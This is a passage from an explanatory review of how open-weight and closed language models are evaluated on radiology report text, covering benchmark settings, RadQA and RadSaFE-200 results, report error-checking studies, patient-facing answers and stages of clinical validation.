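**Temperature.** This setting controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. At zero, a model should give the same answer every time because it always chooses the most probable word, but GPT-4's answers still varied. Over five runs on RadNLI, Liu and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.4 points, which is small but enough to reverse the ranking of two models half a point apart. In *RadLLM*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023) gave 32 models the same temperature of 0.9 when asking them to write a report's impression from its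 findings. That temperature allows a lot of randomness, so a model's score from a single run depends on luck as well as ability. Users can't set the temperature on some newer models. Sinha and McDonald ran 11 of their models at zero but had to leave Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 at their default because Anthropic no longer lets users choose.

Wang and colleagues compared closed and open-weight models more carefully than most. They ran the open-weight models on their own processors, always choosing the most probable word, then repeated the test five times with some randomness to measure the variation.

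Hospitals often quantize open-weight models, storing each weight less precisely so that the model fits their hardware. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 35 at 4 bits. The smaller version may give worse answers under the same name. *Comprehensive testing of large language models for extraction of structured data* found that open-weight models could extract information from pathology reports as accurately as GPT-4, but that the compressed versions, which would fit on a laptop, did not yet perform well enough. A score for the full model may therefore overstate how well a hospital's compressed copy will perform.

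Outside companies also run open-weight models and choose their numerical precision. In *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, a study of error-checking in reports, the researchers accessed Llama through Together AI and usefully stated that it ran at 16 bits without further compression. An open-weight model does not protect privacy by itself, since the reports in this study still went to an outside company.

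**Reasoning budgets.** Users can often set how much a model reasons before it answers. Sinha and McDonald left each model at its maker's default. With no examples in the prompt, Gemini 3 Flash produced an average of 552 tokens (words or pieces of words) per question, and Llama 4 Maverick produced 87. The models count tokens differently, but that can't explain a sixfold difference. Since both had to return the same kind of short answer, Gemini probably spent most of the extra tokens on reasoning. Testing at the defaults is sensible because most users keep them, but it compares a model that reasons for longer with one that answers almost immediately.

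Erickson and Salehi (2026), in *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models*, switched off reasoning where they could and made each general-purpose model answer with a single letter. This equalises effort across models and reduces the compute needed, but it may understate what a reasoning model can do.

### Reports that a service blocks

Closed services often screen what users submit. When Yamagishi and colleagues tried to label 24,446 CT-RATE reports with GPT-5.4, Microsoft's safety filter blocked 12 of them. They left blocked reports out of the analysis for the affected model.

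Twelve blocked reports in 24,446 are too few to change a score noticeably, but in a test of 480 items, five blocked items would account for about one percentage point. Blocked items are also unlikely to be a random sample, because safety filters look for content such as violence, self-harm and sexual material. A report on a stabbing is probably more likely to be blocked than a report on a routine check-up.

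If an outside filter blocks a report for one model and the tester drops it from that model's score, the models are no longer scored on the same questions. The tester should compare the models on the reports that all of them processed, then give a second score that counts every blocked report as a failure. The second score matters more to a hospital, because somebody would have to read the blocked reports. A model on the hospital's own machines has no outside filter, but it may still refuse to answer.

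### Results from 2024's models

The best-known comparison on report text is by Sebastian Nowak and colleagues at University Hospital Bonn. They published it in *Radiology* in 2025 but ran it between May and September 2024, so it describes the models of that year. They tested 17 open-weight models and four closed OpenAI models on 3,927 public English chest X-ray reports, with no solved examples in the prompt, and checked which findings each model extracted.

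The closed model GPT-4o had a macro F1 of 92.4. The open-weight models Mistral-Large and Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) had 92.6 and 92.2, and an older rule-based program had 73.1. The hospital's press release, *From text to structured information securely with AI* (idw, 2025), concludes that closed models had no advantage over some of the open ones.

That summary is fair, with two reservations. First, the 95% confidence intervals for GPT-4o and Mistral-Large both run from about 88 to 96, so the study could have missed a real difference of a few points. The researchers counted a difference as relevant only if the intervals did not overlap, which is less sensitive than comparing the models report by report. Second, the English reports had been public for years, so any of the models could have been trained on them.

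The team also had 18,500 German reports from its own hospital. It could not send these to an outside company, so it tested only open-weight models on them. Mistral-Large scored 91.6 without training and 94.3 after training on 1,000 labelled reports. With more than 3,500 training reports, the largest open-weight model no longer had a relevant advantage over a language model 1,200 times smaller, according to idw. For a fixed list of findings, a hospital with a few thousand labelled reports may therefore gain more from training than from choosing a bigger model.

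*Who labels best?*, published in 2026, compared open-weight models with versions of GPT-4 on CT reports about pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The best models of each kind reached an F1 of 0.98, compared with 0.81 for a rule-based program and 0.92 for a group of eight radiologists, who needed 32.8 hours. Filling in fixed fields from reports that already follow a template, as the models did here, is among the easiest report-reading tasks, so two models that both score 0.98 may differ a good deal on harder questions.

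The researchers then used the language models only on the fields where the rule-based program had failed. The open-weight models got 88.1% of these right and the closed models 91.9%, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.12). Together, the program and the language models labelled 99.8% of reports correctly in about an hour, so the choice between open and closed models mattered much less than how the hospital used them.

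### Results from the models of 2025 and 2026

Sinha and McDonald's test on RadQA is the most recent to include both kinds of model. It covers six closed models (four versions of Claude and two of Gemini) and seven open-weight models, all released between April 2025 and July 2026. The averages below come from the scores they published for each model.

| Solved examples in the prompt | Token F1, closed | Token F1, open-weight | Unanswerable questions answered, closed | Unanswerable questions answered, open-weight |
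|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0 | 66.9 | 14.7% | 19.9% |
| Two answerable questions | 72.2 | 69.2 | 14.8% | 19.0% |
| The same two and one unanswerable question | 70.8 | 68.1 | 14.6% | 14.1% |

The closed models led by 5.1 points with no examples and by 2.7 with three. With no examples, the best closed model, Gemini 3 Flash (74.8), was 3.8 points ahead of the best open-weight model, Llama 4 Maverick (71.0). With three, the best closed model was Claude Sonnet 4.5 (71.7), only 0.6 points ahead of Maverick (71.1), again the best open-weight model. None of these gaps is large enough to interpret safely on a test set of about ten patients.

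Without examples, the only models that invented answers to unanswerable questions significantly more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 were three open-weight ones, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek V3.2. But OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B did so on only 13.0% of these questions, a lower rate than four of the six closed models. Adding the example of an unanswerable question removed the difference between the two groups, mostly because Scout's rate fell sharply. With that example, the open-weight models refused more of the answerable questions than the closed models did (16.4% against 11.7%).

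A group's average also depends on which models are in it. The open-weight group includes Ministral 3 14B, a small model that scored 58.8 without examples. Dropping it would raise the group's average from 66.9 to 68.2. A hospital should compare the particular models it could run.

Sinha and McDonald also tested a safeguard that replaced a model's answer with a refusal unless enough of the other 12 models had also answered the question. Without examples in the prompt, this cut the rate of false answers by 4 points on average, with no detectable change in F1. DeepSeek V3.2 improved the most, by 14 points, and the next three largest improvements were also in open-weight models. Part of these models' weakness is therefore in deciding when to answer, which a hospital can correct without changing the model. However, running 13 models on every question is impractical, and a version that relied on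 closed models would again send reports outside the hospital.

Several other recent studies tested only open-weight models, so they show what a hospital can do locally but not what it would gain from a closed model.

Wang and colleagues (January 2026) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on 1,975 sentences from 500 MIMIC reports. The models were asked to identify sentences that compare a scan with an earlier one, then label the change as "improved", "worsened" or "no change". Compared with earlier labelling methods, they raised the F1 from 82.7 to 94.0 on the first task and from 78.5 to 83.8 on the second. They did less well on "worsened" than on "no change". The team chose Qwen2.5-32B for its speed and accuracy and used it to label another 95,169 reports.

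*Data Extraction From Oncology Imaging Reports by Large Language Models*, also from 2026, tested locally hosted models on 300 German reports about cancer patients. All of them were about as good as people at recording which organs had metastases (tumours that have spread), but worse at classifying how a patient had responded to treatment. Reports usually name the organs with metastases, but judging a response requires comparing several findings with an earlier scan.

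Erickson and Salehi's models were the newest, from 2026, and ran on a single desktop machine. They answered yes/no questions about findings in 1,000 CT-RATE reports and 1,000 Spanish chest X-ray reports. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a report that contains a finding than to one that doesn't. Qwen3.8-27B reached about 0.99 on both sets, so a closed model could do only slightly better on this kind of question. Even a model with 3 billion parameters reached 0.95.

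The largest recent gap between closed and open-weight models comes from choosing the right scan from a request form, which is a different task from reading reports. Bahaaeldin and colleagues found that GPT-5-Thinking got 76% of the forms entirely right, while the best open-weight models got 41%. The models were much closer on each separate decision, such as the type of scan or the body region, but a form counted as right only if every decision was correct, so small differences added up.

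These studies suggest that open-weight models have caught up with closed models at finding what a report plainly states, but that closed models may still lead on tasks that need several judgements at once. The evidence for that lead is thin, because no study here compares the newest releases of both kinds on harder questions about report text. The newest closed model in any of these studies, Claude Opus 5, dates from July 2026, and published comparisons will nearly always be a few releases behind.

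### Two datasets called RadQA

A reader who searches for recent RadQA results may find a much higher score than any of these. Wizwand's leaderboard, *SOTA Radiology Question Answering benchmarks and papers with code*, lists 91 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on "RadQA and Board-RadQA Combined". The next row lists 69.09 for RadBERT, an older radiology model, on "RadQA". Because the two rows name different test sets, the 22-point gap doesn't show how much better Gemini is at reading reports.

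Gemini 3.1 Pro's 91% is a score on questions about radiology knowledge, not about reports. It comes from *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), which tested 34 models on 169 multiple-choice questions, divided into Benchmark-RadQA (104 questions) and Board-RadQA (65 questions). Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82% right by itself and 91% when it also received a summary of relevant material that a separate system had gathered from a radiology reference collection. On the RadQA of Soni and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a token F1 of 73.8 in Sinha and McDonald's test.

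*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reuses the same questions under a third name, RadSaFE-200, which combines the sets of 104 and 65 questions with 31 new ones. High scores on RadSaFE-200 and the earlier sets are therefore largely one result counted twice. Readers can identify a test by its number of questions and what the model received. If there are 614 questions and a report, it is the report-reading test.

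### What a comparable result must state

Two checklists cover much of what a study should report. MI-CLEAR-LLM (2024) is a short checklist for studies of language models' accuracy in healthcare. It covers the model version, the handling of randomness, the exact prompts and whether the test data were independent of the training data. TRIPOD-LLM (2025) is much longer and extends an established guideline for clinical prediction models to language models. Neither was designed specifically for questions about radiology reports, so neither covers issues such as how to treat unanswerable questions.

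The table below lists the minimum requirements for comparing a closed model with an open-weight one on radiology report text, and applies them to Sinha and McDonald's study.

| Item | What to state | Sinha and McDonald |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Dataset, split, number of items and what the model receives | RadQA test set, 614 questions on 104 reports |
| Data route | Where the reports went and on what terms | Bedrock and Vertex AI, with zero retention |
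| Version | Exact identifier, release date and dates of the runs | Identifiers and release dates, but no run dates |
| Weights | Precision and software for each open-weight model | Not stated |
| Prompt | Full text, examples and any differences between models | Released with the code, one system prompt per family |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning, length limit and number of runs | All stated, with one scored answer per question and prompt |
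| Failures | Number of blocked, refused or unreadable replies and how they scored | 3 of 31,928 predictions, scored as refusals |
| Scoring | Measure, accepted answers and separate results for unanswerable questions | All stated |
| Contamination | What the researchers checked | Not tested, and they acknowledge it |
| Uncertainty | Intervals resampled by patient, and paired comparisons | Paired tests, but intervals resampled by report |

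This is one of the better-documented studies of its kind, but its limitations affect how to read the results. For a hospital, the most important one is that the study doesn't report weight precision. The open-weight models ran on Bedrock, and a hospital that installs a compressed version of Llama 4 Maverick may not get the same score of 71.0. The confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because they were computed by resampling reports instead of patients. Each model also answered each question only once, so it's impossible to tell how much of a small difference in scores comes from run-to-run variation.

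Sinha and McDonald could not publish the full prompts because the solved examples contain MIMIC text, which the data agreement forbids sharing. They instead released code that includes the instructions but no report text. When a researcher with PhysioNet access runs the code, it finds the examples by their identifiers in that researcher's own copy of RadQA and rebuilds the full prompt. Anyone with that access can therefore repeat the test on a newer model, or on the compressed version of a model that a hospital plans to use.

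## What a score says about fitness for clinical use

Gemini 3 Flash's score of 74.8 on RadQA measures how closely its answers matched those of two physicians on questions about roughly ten patients at one Boston hospital. A hospital considering the model needs to know whether it is safe and useful for a particular task, with the hospital's own reports and staff. Six claims must be true for the score to support the conclusion that it is.

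1. The score reflects skill, not wrong gold labels, luck or test items that the model saw in training.
2. The skill carries over to the hospital's own reports.
3. It carries over to the questions that the hospital's users will ask.
4. The reports are right about the patients.
5. The model's remaining errors are rare enough and mild enough to tolerate.
6. People work better with the model than without it.

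A label audit and a careful comparison can provide much of the evidence needed to establish the first claim. The other five need evidence from outside the benchmark.

### Other hospitals, other questions and mistaken reports

Radiologists outside Boston use different templates, abbreviations and languages. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well Alibaba's Qwen3 found errors in the text of reports at one Chinese hospital and then at another. Its balanced accuracy (the share it got right in each class, averaged over the classes) was 0.98 at the first hospital and 0.94 at the second, so most of its skill carried over. But both hospitals are affiliated with the same university, and the same two radiologists labelled the reports from both. A hospital in another country could see a larger drop. Results also varied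 by body part. At the second hospital, macro F1 on reports with errors was 0.97 for the chest and 0.84 for the spine, so a spine clinic could not rely on the overall figure.

Users' questions also differ from test questions. Yue and colleagues saw the best emrQA program lose 40% of its performance on questions that experts had newly written, and patients' questions differ even more from a benchmark's. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) collected 200 Reddit posts in which people asked about their radiology reports. They sorted the questions into ten kinds and found about four kinds in each post. Three quarters of the questions fell into four groups: what a finding means for the patient's future, what should happen next, what the report means as a whole, and what a term means. A RadQA item has one well-defined question whose answer, if there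 is one, is in the report, whereas a patient's report often does not contain what the patient most wants to know.

The report may also be wrong. *RadCLARE*, which describes a program for finding errors in reports, cites estimates that 3–5% of US radiology reports contain an error on an average day, and that the rate can reach 10–15%. A report question-answering test cannot detect these errors because its gold labels come from the report text. If a radiologist overlooks a fracture and writes "no fracture", a model that repeats this is marked correct. A clinician who reads the report would be misled in the same way, so the model adds no new error. But a one-line answer may leave out signs of the mistake that someone reading the whole report might notice, such as a contradiction between the findings and the impression, or a radiologist's complaint that the image was blurred.

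### RadSaFE-200: which wrong answers are dangerous

Accuracy counts every wrong answer equally. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* introduced RadSaFE-200 to distinguish dangerous errors from the rest. Its 200 items are examination-style multiple-choice questions. Most describe a patient and the findings and ask for the diagnosis, and none includes a report. Before any model was run, a radiologist gave each of the 865 answer options three yes/no labels.

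- An option is **high-risk** if acting on it could plausibly cause meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement.
- It is **unsafe** if the option itself directly supports an unsafe diagnosis, interpretation or recommendation. This label is stricter.
- It is a **contradiction** if it directly conflicts with the radiologist's short explanation of the right answer.

For instance, mistaking a blood clot in the lung for pneumonia would presumably be high-risk, while mistaking one harmless bone growth for another would not. A fourth measure, dangerous overconfidence, covers wrong answers that are high-risk or unsafe and that the model gives consistently when asked the same question many times.

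The researchers ran 34 models on local hardware under six conditions. In three, the models saw the question alone, the question with the radiologist's explanation, or the question with that explanation and one distracting sentence. In the other three, a program added material from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference. It supplied the result of a single search, a summary written after several rounds of searching, or as much text as the model could take in. The figures are averages over the 34 models.

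| What the model received | Accuracy | High-risk | Unsafe | Contradiction | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 73.5% | 12.0% | 1.8% | 12.7% | 8.0% |
| Radiologist's explanation | 94.1% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| Explanation and a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 0.2% | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| Single search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 1.9% | 11.7% | 5.7% |
| Several rounds of searching | 78.1% | 10.3% | 1.6% | 9.0% | 8.0% |
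| As much text as possible | 74.0% | 10.6% | 2.0% | 11.6% | 6.0% |

Accuracy was 2.1 points higher with several rounds of search than with a single search, but high-risk answers were also 0.7 points higher and dangerous overconfidence 2.3 points higher. On a 200-item test, those last two increases equal one to two questions and about five questions, so the effect is modest. Over most of the table, accuracy and safety improved or worsened together, and 40% to 47% of wrong answers were high-risk in every condition.

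Individual systems with nearly the same accuracy could still differ in how dangerous their errors were, and a hospital comparing only accuracy would miss this. The researchers also had groups of three models vote on the answers. Given only the question, one group got 173 of the 200 items right and another got 171, but the first gave 9 high-risk answers and the second gave 15.

Confidence did not help identify the high-risk answers. With the question alone, average confidence was 94.9% on correct answers and 87.8% on high-risk ones, too close for a program to filter out the high-risk answers with a threshold.

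The absolute rates depend on who did the labelling. A second, less experienced radiologist relabelled every option without seeing the original labels and agreed on 59.8% of the high-risk labels, 79.4% of the unsafe labels and 61.7% of the contradictions. For a yes/no label, 59.8% is not far above what guessing could give. The rates also should not be applied to questions about reports. The closest condition is the one with the radiologist's explanation, since there too the model has a text that supports the answer. But the radiologist wrote that text knowing the answer, and it was typically only 32 words long. A real report is longer and supports the answer less directly.

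### Errors that many models share

When the models were given only the question, 15 of the 200 items each drew high-risk answers from more than half of the 34 models. The published counts add up to roughly 816 high-risk answers, and those 15 items account for 374 of them, or 46%. All 34 models missed one of the 15, a diagnosis in paediatric neuroradiology, and 33 of them chose a high-risk option. When three models voted, all three picked the same wrong option on 5.9% of the questions on average. Agreement between models is therefore weaker reassurance than it may seem, because models tend to get the same questions wrong.

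Farajiamiri and colleagues studied the same problem with their own set of 34 models, including closed ones, on the 169 older questions that RadSaFE-200 reuses. The two studies share these questions and several researchers, so they are not independent. Giving every model the same summary of reference material raised the average share of models that answered correctly from 74% to 81%. The models also agreed more, with the median share choosing the most popular answer rising from 85% to 97%. But on 11 questions they converged more strongly on a wrong answer, and the number of questions on which the most popular answer was wrong rose from 16 to 20. That increase of four could be chance, but a majority vote did not improve even though the typical model did.

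When models answer questions about the same report, an ambiguous sentence can mislead all of them. A hospital that uses a second model to check the first should measure how often both make the same mistake on its own reports.

Farajiamiri and colleagues also had three clinicians rate how severe the consequences of each wrong option would be, and describe 72% of 572 incorrect outputs as moderately or highly severe. But the 169 questions have exactly 572 wrong options (104 × 3 + 65 × 4), so the 72% is the share of wrong options rated that severe, not how often models chose them. The clinicians also agreed barely more than chance would predict, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.02. Severity is what a hospital most needs to know about an error, and both studies found that doctors don't judge it consistently without a detailed rule.

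### Two tests of error-checking, with opposite results

Answering examination questions is very different from hospital work. Checking reports for errors is closer, and two studies from 2026 came to very different conclusions about whether general-purpose models can do this task.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues published the more favourable study in October. They gathered 95,582 reports on X-rays, CT and MRI scans from the first hospital and 44,839 from the second. Two radiologists with 18 and 21 years of experience independently checked the reports for errors that can be found from the text alone: a finding missing from one of the sections, a contradiction between sections, a wrong side, a wrong word, or a mistake in a unit or number. Before they discussed their differences, their Cohen's kappa on whether a report contained an error was 0.783 at the first hospital and 0.850 at the second. They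 agreed on 97.9% of reports at the first hospital, but mostly because so many had no errors. Scoring one radiologist's labels against the other's there would give an F1 of only 0.79 for identifying reports with errors.

The team tried five models on 10,000 of the reports, two of them closed (Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro) and three open-weight (DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama 4 and Qwen3). They chose Qwen3, which had the highest accuracy, 0.96. Accuracy is a weak basis for that choice because only 4.6% of the first hospital's reports contained an error, so a program that flagged no reports would have scored about 0.95. Qwen3's results on all of that hospital's reports are more convincing. It caught 99% of the reports with errors, and 90% of the reports it flagged did contain one.

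Qwen3 and three radiologists, with 10, 6 and 3 years of experience, then checked 300 reports containing 335 errors. They scored a point for each error they found and put in the right category. Qwen3 scored 320 points and the radiologists scored 223, 178 and 152. Qwen3 took 6 seconds per report, and the radiologists took about a minute. These results overstate Qwen3's advantage in practice. Every report contained an error, so nobody could lose points for a false alarm. A radiologist who found an error but put it in the wrong category got no point. The radiologists also worked without the scans, which they would normally have.

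*GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, published in June, tested models differently, by asking them to find errors planted in radiology reports. Two radiologists translated 256 reports from a German-language hospital into English and made four copies of each, with one planted error per copy. The errors were a finding in the wrong place, something physically impossible, an inconsistency that affected the diagnosis, or an unsuitable recommendation. GPT-4.1 flagged 66.5% of the 1,024 copies and Llama 3.3 flagged 54.0%. Both did worst on the impossible findings, such as "metal calcifications" in a membrane of the brain. GPT-4.1 caught 46% of these in CT reports and 34% in MRI reports. It did best on unsuitable recommendations, catching 72% to 85% depending on the type of scan.

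Several differences could explain the gap between the two studies.

The models differed, but their age is an unlikely explanation. The GPT-4.1 version dates from April 2025 and the Qwen3 version, judging by its number (2507), from July 2025.

The prompts probably mattered more. The June researchers wanted a baseline, so they gave no examples or medical context, did no tuning, and ran each model once. The October team used a prompt written for quality checks. A plain prompt can make a model look much less able than it is, as Liu and colleagues found when they gave GPT-4 more solved examples.

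The errors also differed. The October study used errors that radiologists had actually made, many of them wrong words or misnumbered lines. The June team planted errors that could harm a patient, and some are hard to see from the text. If a report mentions a brain lesion once and someone changes "right" to "left", nothing else in the report may contradict it. Two radiologists checked the planted errors, but the team never had radiologists search for them under the same conditions.

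The June test had no clean reports, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The October test had tens of thousands of clean reports but no severity grades for its errors. The June dataset is public, and running Qwen3 on it with the October prompt would show how much of the difference comes from the errors themselves. Until somebody does that, claims that models can or cannot check reports apply only to particular combinations of model, prompt and error.

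### Rare errors and false alarms

Most real reports are clean, so even a good checker can raise more false alarms than true ones. With sensitivity *s*, specificity *c* and prevalence *p*, the share of alarms that are right is:

positive predictive value = *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*))

If 1% of reports contain an error, a checker with a specificity of 90% raises about ten false alarms for each error it finds. Kim, Lee and colleagues use this example in *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* (June 2026) to explain why only 6% of GPT-4's alarms were right in an earlier experiment on 10,000 real reports.

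They then tried to do better on 1,000 reports from MIMIC-III, none of which hospital staff had marked as erroneous. In the simplest version, OpenAI's o3 checked each full report for errors with a single prompt. In the second, a cheap model first removed everything except the findings and impression. The third kept that step but split o3's work between two prompts, one to list possible errors and another to re-examine each of them in the context of the full text. Physicians and radiologists checked every error that was flagged.

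| Version | Real errors found | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 12 | 179 | 6.3% |
| Text extracted first | 13 | 151 | 7.9% |
| Extracted, searched, then rechecked | 14 | 74 | 15.9% |

The third version more than halved the false alarms and still caught every real error that the other versions had caught. Many of the alarms it removed came from reading too literally. One report stated that there were no masses in the pelvis and later described tumours in the pelvic bones. The simpler versions flagged this as a contradiction, but radiologists describe the pelvic cavity and the pelvic bones separately. Even so, five in six of the remaining alarms were false. Nobody read the reports that all three versions had passed as clean, so the number of errors they missed is unknown.

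Most of the cost of false alarms is the time people spend checking them. Kim and colleagues put a US radiologist's time at $4.74 a minute. If each alarm took a minute to check, checking the alarms would cost about $905 per 1,000 reports for the simplest version and $417 for the third, while running the models cost $9.72 and $5.57. Radiologists who see fifteen false alarms for every real one may also stop reading the alarms.

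In the Chinese study, 90% of the alarms were right, partly because errors were more common there but mostly because Qwen3 raised few false alarms. On the published figures, it raised them on about 0.5% of clean reports, compared with about 18% for the one-prompt version. If 4.6% of the one-prompt version's reports had contained errors and it had caught them all, its positive predictive value would still have been only 21%. If Qwen3 had also caught every error, its positive predictive value would have been about 74% even where only 1.4% of reports contained an error. It is unclear whether Qwen3 could keep its false-alarm rate so low on long English reports from an intensive-care hospital.

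What counts as a false alarm also depends on the judge. *Generative LLMs as Automatic Proofreaders of Radiology Reports*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a test on 55,339 real chest X-ray reports from a New York hospital. Two models independently flagged the same type of error in 606 of them, and two radiologists reviewed 200 of these. Both radiologists confirmed the error in 99 reports, and at least one did in 163. The positive predictive value is therefore 50% if both radiologists must confirm the error and 82% if one is enough.

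### When patients read the answers

A radiologist can spot a bad answer about a report more easily than a patient can, so calibration is important. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that a reader knows when to doubt it.

Shin and colleagues used their ten kinds of question to generate 2,000 simulated patient questions about 200 MIMIC reports. GPT-4o mini, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered each question twice, once from the report alone and once with the patient's age, sex, race and insurance added, and rated their own confidence from 1 to 10. An LLM judge marked the 12,000 answers, and radiologists checked 1,200 of the marks. The models explained terms accurately 98.1% of the time, but their accuracy fell to 82.3% on questions about how sure the radiologist was of a diagnosis, where the hedged language of reports matters most. These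 models are old now, but the pattern is worth testing for in newer ones.

The models' confidence scores gave almost no information about whether their answers were accurate. Of 146 answers with clinically significant misinformation, 129 (88.4%) had a confidence of 8 or more. The models gave nearly all their answers 8 or more, right or wrong, so this share is about what one would expect if confidence were unrelated to accuracy. Claude was a partial exception, rating about 97% of its answers at 8 or above but only 16 of its 26 serious errors. A patient-facing service should not display such a score as if it were a probability.

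Adding the patient's details raised the odds of an inadequate answer by 11%, a small effect that was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.044). In one case, the report on an 87-year-old after an accident concluded that nothing relevant had changed, but a model given the patient's age told the patient about a rib fracture that the report did not confirm.

In *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026) tested whether plain-language summaries change to match changes in the report. They swapped terms in the impression, for example "mild" for "severe", and had models summarise the altered reports. Under these swaps, a GPT-5 judge found invented content in 28–30% of GPT-5-mini's summaries, 35–36% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 41–42% of those by MedGemma, Google's medical model. GPT-5-mini did best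 of the six models, but its summaries still failed to reflect 23.7% of the changes to anatomical terms and 22.3% of the changes to how certain the radiologist was.

Some of the altered reports were deliberately implausible, so these rates are closer to worst-case rates than everyday ones. They are also uncertain, because the judge's agreement with two radiologists had a macro F1 of about 0.55, and the radiologists' agreement with each other was no better, at 0.53. The method works well for testing whether changing one word in a report changes the answer, and a hospital could run the same test on its own reports and questions.

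### Benchmarks as a cheap first screen

Benchmarks are still useful because they are quick and cheap, and once built they need no clinicians' time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues put the cost of checking a report at between $0.00035 and $0.00347, and at similar prices running the whole RadQA test set would cost a few dollars at most. A hospital can test a dozen models in an afternoon and rule out most of them.

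A low score is stronger evidence against clinical use than a high score is for it. A model that often answers questions the report does not address, or often misreads statements that a finding is absent, will probably make the same errors on a hospital's own reports, which are unlikely to be easier. A high score justifies only further evaluation. Because prompts can change results so much, a hospital should retest a low-scoring model with a better prompt before rejecting it. The benchmark remains useful after a hospital chooses a model, because rerunning it on a new version is a fast way to check whether anything got worse.

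When a hospital is screening models, a separate score for each type of question is more useful than one overall score, because it lets the hospital rule out a model that does poorly on the one skill the hospital's task requires.

### Testing on local reports

The next step is to test the system on the hospital's own reports, with questions from the people who will use it and labels from the hospital's clinicians. Part of the test set should be a random sample, so that findings and errors are as common as in daily work and the positive predictive value applies there. Rare but important findings need extra reports, scored separately. Some hospitals can get labels with little extra work from their records of corrections. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, started from 4,480 reports with modification records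 from one hospital, so the errors had occurred in practice.

Clinicians should also grade how serious each wrong answer is. Each grade should have a definition with examples, because broad labels such as "moderate" led to the disagreements described above. A workable definition might be "could change treatment within a day".

Severe errors are rare, and a small test can easily miss them. If a model makes none in *n* unrelated answers, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which comes from solving (1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05 for the rate *r*. A model that makes no severe errors in 300 answers could therefore still make one in every 100, or ten a week at 1,000 questions a week. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 answers without a severe error, more than most hospitals can label in advance. Much of the evidence about severe errors therefore has to come from later stages.

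### The silent trial

In a silent trial, the model processes live reports while nobody involved in care sees its output. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* describes how this stage, also known as shadow mode, lets researchers see the real mix of cases and workflow, which old data may not capture. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, a study from the British health service, researchers first ran an image-reading system in shadow mode and reviewed its output afterwards. *AI as an intervention* places silent trials before randomised trials, which can measure whether patients do better but are expensive.

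For error-checking, a silent trial is simple to arrange, since the model can read each new report as it arrives. Clinicians are less likely to type questions into a system that never replies, so a hospital could instead collect the questions that doctors phone in to the radiology department and give those to the model. The trial would reveal faults that a benchmark does not, such as reports that a safety filter blocks, slow replies at busy hours, and addenda that arrive after the model has answered, but it cannot reveal how people respond to the answers.

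*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found that researchers run and report silent trials in very different ways, and that no standard exists.

### Medical-device rules

Before live use, a hospital has to find out whether the software is legally a medical device. In the United States, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition in 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance issued in January, explains which kinds. The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that the exclusion does not cover software intended to analyse medical images. According to the research-training provider CITI Program, the software must also work with medical information such as patient data, support the clinician's decision without driving it, and let the clinician see the reasons behind its output. CITI Program adds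 that software for patients and caregivers generally counts as a device. A tool that reads only report text and shows a doctor the sentence behind each answer might therefore qualify for the exclusion, while the same tool in a patient app probably would not. In the European Union, Regulation 2017/745 covers software that its maker intends for a medical purpose such as diagnosis. Its Rule 11 puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, which normally requires an assessment by an outside body. Under both sets of rules, classification depends primarily on the software's intended use, not on a benchmark score.

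### Supervised use

Once clinicians see the answers, the hospital can measure whether the system helps them. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) describes a small pilot in which 22 radiologists, 17 of them still in training, used open-weight models on the hospital's own machines through ten fixed prompts. They rated the quality of report translation 9.5 out of 10 and of language correction 8.5. Assigning diagnostic codes scored 9.0 for clinical potential but 3.5 for time saved, because checking the model's codes took about as long as looking them up. These ratings are opinions, not measurements of accuracy, but the coding result is a warning that a model can be good at a task and still save little time.

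Supervision also fails if the supervisors trust the system too much, a habit known as automation bias. In Shin and colleagues' study, individual radiologists who were looking for faults in the models' answers initially missed an average of 12.4% of them. A busy doctor who is not looking for faults would probably miss more. A hospital can measure this by planting a few wrong answers in a practice set and counting how many the staff catch. Showing the relevant sentence of the report beside each answer should make wrong answers easier to catch.

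### Monitoring

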